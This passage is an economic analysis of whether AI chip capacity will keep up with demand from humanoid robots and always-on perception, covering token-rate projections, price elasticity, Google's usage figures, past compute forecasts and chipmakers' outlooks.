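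That figure understates how many tokens the chips could read. Epoch AI's model estimates 160 billion a second for short requests, 40 times as many, and the racks could read about 300 billion if they did nothing else. From 160 billion, reaching parity requires a 100,000-fold increase. At 3.4-fold annual growth from the end of 2025, that takes 9.4 years, so parity arrives in 2035 instead of 2038.

### The projection with other token rates and robot numbers

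The table uses the same corrected starting point and 3.4-fold growth, but varies the number of machines and how much each one takes in. The smaller fleet is the high case for humanoids in 2030, with 7.5 million robots working 20 hours a day. Each date is when these racks and their successors could handle the stream if they did nothing else.

| Machines running at once | Tokens per second each | Total tokens per second | Capacity reaches this |
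|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 billion | 3 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 2035 |
| 5.3 billion | 10,320 (sharp only where it looks) | 5.5 × 10¹³ | 2030 |
| 5.3 billion | 258 (one frame a second) | 1.4 × 10¹² | 2027 |
| 6.25 million | 3 million | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 2029 |
| 6.25 million | 1,536 (three cameras, twice a second) | 9.6 × 10⁹ | before the end of 2025 |
| 6.25 million | 258 | 1.6 × 10⁹ | before the end of 2025 |

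If each humanoid processes 258 tokens a second, the world's chips will be able to run one for every waking person next year. That rate covers only one frame a second, which is too little for a robot, so it is a lower bound. A rate of 10,320 tokens a second is a more reasonable guess at what a capable machine might need, and it gives a date five years earlier than 3 million tokens a second does.

For plausible numbers of robots, the share of capacity they would need depends almost entirely on the token rate. By the end of 2030, the same growth would raise capacity to about 7 × 10¹³ input tokens a second. The 6.25 million humanoids would need about a quarter of that if each used 3 million tokens a second, and about one part in 8,000 if each used 1,536. Even the roughly 55,000 humanoids built so far would need 165 billion tokens a second if they all ran at once at the higher rate, slightly more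 than all those racks could process at the end of 2025.

The high rate is also hard to reconcile with the capacity estimate. A humanoid taking in 3 million tokens a second would fill Epoch AI's short request of 8,000 tokens in under three milliseconds, and the longest request in 43 milliseconds. A robot that remembered more than 43 milliseconds of input would need far more attention computation per token, or a design that discards most of what it sees, in which case the 3 million tokens would not reach the large model. On the other hand, a robot that used a model with 3 billion active parameters instead of Kimi K2.6's 32 billion would need about a tenth of the arithmetic, which would bring the dates forward by about two years.

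mithils3 concedes that the chart seems to contradict the essay's title, since the fleets do catch up in the 2030s. The claim that there will never be enough rests on a separate argument. In the past, the essay says, a few small groups of inventors thought up the new uses for computers, and gluts occurred whenever capacity outran their ideas. Now computation itself produces intelligence that can invent uses, so any surplus turns into more demand.

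Some evidence for this comes from inside AI companies. In *I/O 2026*, Pichai (2026) told developers that Google's developer tools processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than 3 trillion in May. This was largely AI writing software for the people who build AI. Robot makers have ideas, but they lack gears, factories and robots that reliably finish the job, and a surplus of chips would not supply the gears or factories. A new use also adds to demand only if someone will pay what it costs.

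### When cheaper computation raises total use

People who doubt predictions of a glut usually argue that people use more of anything that becomes cheaper. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that using a resource more efficiently tends to increase total consumption of it, and *Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies his argument to AI. Its example is DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that released a leading model in January 2025 that cost about a tenth of the usual amount to run. Cheap tokens then made it worthwhile to process documents in bulk or translate speech as people talk. But use was already growing quickly, so the timing does not show how much of the increase came from the lower price.

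Whether total spending rises as the price falls depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. According to *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a paper on cryptocurrency systems that do useful calculations, total spending rises as the price falls if elasticity is above 1, stays the same if it is exactly 1, and falls if it is below 1. A company that spends its whole token budget every year, whatever the price, has an elasticity of 1.

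The effect of a price fall on total computation also depends on its cause. If a smaller model lowers the price, total arithmetic shrinks unless use grows by at least the same factor, but if cheaper chips lower it, any extra use adds to the total. The table shows a tenfold fall in price.

| Elasticity | Tokens used | Total operations, if the model needs a tenth as many per token | Total operations, if chips become ten times cheaper |
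|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged | 10 times |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times | 32 times |

Most of the recent fall in the cost of a given ability has come from software and smaller models, so the middle column is more relevant. In that case, greater efficiency increases total computation only if the elasticity of demand is above 1.

Demand for computation may well respond less to price in robots, because computation is only part of the cost of a robot. At eight hours of work a day, a humanoid costs about $3.40 an hour. Reading 1,536 tokens a second at Google's cheapest listed price adds $1.38, or 29% of the total. Even if robot owners respond strongly to price, so that a 1% cut in the hourly cost raises use by 2%, a 10% cut in the price of computation lowers the hourly cost by 2.9% and raises use by only about 6%. Owners then spend less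 on computation than before. At 3 million tokens a second, computation would cost about $2,700 an hour, nearly all of the total. The same 10% cut would then raise use by about 20%, and spending on computation would rise.

Cheaper computation increases demand most while computation is the main obstacle, and less once machines are affordable. Watching also has a natural limit, unlike writing text. AI glasses cannot watch for more than 24 hours a day, and only 8 billion people could wear them. Once everyone wears them all day, cheaper tokens can add to demand only through larger models or sharper images. Owners would buy those while perception remained unreliable, but would have less reason to once it matched a person's.

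### What Google's traffic shows

Google has published more figures on use than most companies. Pichai has reported monthly totals, and a second series counts the tokens that outside developers process through Google's models each minute.

| Measure | Date | Tokens | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All products, per month | May 2024 | 9.7 trillion | |
| | May 2025 | 480 trillion | about 50 times |
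| | May 2026 | 3,200 trillion | 6.7 times |
| Developers' use, per minute | Third quarter of 2025 | 7 billion | |
| | Third quarter of 2026 | nearly 32 billion | 4.6 times |

Pichai (2025) gave the 7 billion figure on an earnings call. Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) gives the next two figures, 10 billion and 16 billion. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) gives the latest, 22 billion, which also appears in Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026). Quarterly growth has ranged from about 38% to 60%, with no clear slowdown within the year.

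Prices fell over the same years. OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in 2020, and by early 2026 Google offered a model at least as good for $0.10, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). That is a 600-fold drop, or about threefold a year. Spending nevertheless rose. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $31 billion on capital investments in 2022 and expects to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building* (2026). The cost of each answer in Google's AI search mode was at its lowest since launch, but Alphabet said demand was still outpacing its investment.

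Google's totals suggest an elasticity above 1, but they aren't enough to determine it, because demand itself shifted while prices changed. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) separates the response to price from this shift, in which customers replace single questions with agents that take many steps. Better models and more users would have increased spending even at constant prices. The totals are even less useful for estimating the elasticity for cameras.

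The slowdown from 50-fold to sevenfold growth is equally ambiguous. Google cannot process more tokens than its chips allow, so its token counts measure demand only when it has chips to spare. While customers are waiting for capacity, growth in tokens depends on how fast Google can add chips and make its models more efficient. Sevenfold growth is also a weak basis for the humanoid projection, because part of it came from switching to smaller models, which a company cannot do indefinitely.

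### How earlier forecasts turned out

mithils3 supports the case for endless demand with a list of people who underestimated computing, including a remark that 640 kilobytes of memory ought to be enough for anybody. Bill Gates almost certainly never made it, as the essay notes. A list like this contains only the forecasts that were too low. Tesla's plan to build at least 50,000 humanoids in 2026 would belong on the opposite list.

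During the dot-com boom, companies laid optical fibre that they expected internet traffic to fill. Much of it went unused for years, as mithils3 recounts, until streaming video and cloud computing arrived. The forecast was right in the long run, but the traffic came too late for investors who needed it in the first few years. Chips left idle that long would fare worse, because newer chips make them obsolete much faster than fibre ages.

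The best-documented forecast of a slowdown is Lohn and Musser's *AI and Compute* (2022), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Between 2012 and 2018, the computation used to train the largest AI models doubled every 3.4 months. Lohn and Musser calculated that if this trend continued, training the largest model would cost more than the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion laser laboratory, by October 2022, and more than the US economy produces in a year by June 2026. If each dollar bought twice as much computation every two years, the June 2026 date would move only eleven months later. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, "certainly well before 2026".

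The trend had already broken by 2020, when training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a fifth of the predicted amount. The trend implied roughly 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP by mid-2025, several hundred times as much as Grok 4 used.

Growth slowed but was still very fast. Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much computation to train as GPT-3 had five years earlier, so computation grew about 4.4 times a year and doubled about every five and a half months. Lohn and Musser's main forecast, that growth would probably slow rather than stop, was correct. They were less accurate in expecting developers to turn partly away from scale, towards better algorithms and specific applications. They also considered traffic between processors arguably the main obstacle to larger models, but Google can now spread one training run over more than a million chips at several sites, according to Pichai. He said in July that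 the next generation of models needed "much larger base models". Lohn and Musser described $2 billion for a single model as a very high price that a nation-state could afford. Figure has since committed $3.5 billion to renting chips.

Their report also includes a case closer to perception. In the early years of the boom, the largest models were image classifiers. Once these began to beat people on some tests, researchers moved on to games and then to language, and the largest models kept using more computation. By 2022, the best image classifier took only two days to train on 512 of Google's chips. Demand for computation to label photographs levelled off once the results were good enough, while total demand rose because people found other uses for computation. Something similar could happen with always-on perception. Machines that follow what happens in a room as well as a person does could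 become cheap and ordinary, while computing remains scarce for unrelated reasons.

### Forecasts from companies that sell chips

The forecast that deals most directly with robots comes from Jensen Huang, the seller with the most to gain from them, who expects physical AI revenue to grow tenfold within a decade. Lohn and Musser cite estimates that the computation a dollar buys has doubled every 2.3 years on average since the 1940s, and every three to five years in the decade before they wrote. At those rates, ten times the revenue would buy between 40 and 200 times as much computation a year. AI chips have improved faster than that lately, but even several times more computation would be far below the 100,000-fold increase that mithils3's humanoid projection requires.

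Other institutions' figures cover only part of the question. IDC's forecast of 750,000 humanoid robots a year by 2030 does not include how much computation each will use. The electricity figures that *Photons = Tokens* takes from the International Energy Agency and other researchers separate training from inference, but not video from text.

Chipmakers' forecasts for AI as a whole are far more confident. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, says that demand exceeds supply and expects revenue to grow more than 80% in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*. The memory maker Micron has already contracted more than 75% of its deliveries for its 2027 financial year, which is better evidence than a prediction. Still, all of these companies need investors to believe that demand will last, because they are paying for factories and supplies years in advance. NVIDIA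 has also invested in some of its customers, and Fakti reports estimates that these could provide about a quarter of NVIDIA's revenue next year.

Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI is one of the largest buyers, has warned that the forecasts overlap. At an event held by the news company Semafor on 16 November, he said several chipmakers were each counting on huge orders from OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others (Duprey, 2026, *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*). Data centres take time to build, and space filled with one chipmaker's chips is not available for another's. Altman still expects demand to grow over the long term and says supply is short at present. He has an interest in giving the warning, since OpenAI would pay less if its suppliers worried about finding customers.

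The supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects Google to ship 14 to 15 million of its AI chips in 2028 and 16 to 18 million in 2029. He also estimates that OpenAI will seek about 12 million over those two years and Anthropic about 14 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *More Pain For NVDA?*. Together, the two companies would take 79% to 87% of the total, leaving little for Google itself or anyone else. Either Google will have to make more chips or the two companies will not receive everything they want. If OpenAI and Anthropic are asking NVIDIA and AMD for similar volumes, adding up the suppliers' forecasts counts the same demand more than once.

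If demand fell short, companies that borrowed to build data centres would suffer first. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter of 2026, and the net debt of its rival IREN rose from $216 million to $4.43 billion. Neither could wait years for new uses to appear, as the owners of dark fibre had to.

### How far ahead "the foreseeable future" reaches

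Customers have placed orders for AI chips that extend to about 2028 or 2029. Kuo says that orders for most AI chips are visible to between late 2027 and mid-2028, and orders for Google's chips to 2029. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's latest filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some of which extend past 2031. Demand for computation will therefore probably be high over these few years, although Asianet Newsable reports a widespread expectation that AI spending will peak in 2028. Very little of this demand comes from machines that watch their surroundings, since physical AI provides about 3% of NVIDIA's revenue.

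If it means the mid-2030s, the forecast depends on growth rates that companies probably cannot maintain. Alphabet's capital spending has grown about 59% a year since 2022, and nine more years at that pace would bring it to about $13 trillion in 2035. Lohn and Musser's reasoning also applies here, so growth in supply has to slow at some point unless chips improve much faster. If supply growth stayed at 3.4-fold until the end of 2028 and then fell to twofold, parity for mithils3's humanoids would move from 2035 to 2040. A shortage could last just as long with far fewer machines if their token rates rose as fast as the chips improved. That depends on how much detail a capable robot needs, which developers should learn well before 2035.

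The data cover too short a period to support a forecast beyond the mid-2030s. The trend that Lohn and Musser studied held from about 2012 to 2020, before training runs fell behind it. Google's published token counts cover two years, and Epoch AI's growth rate for chip sales covers only the period since 2024.
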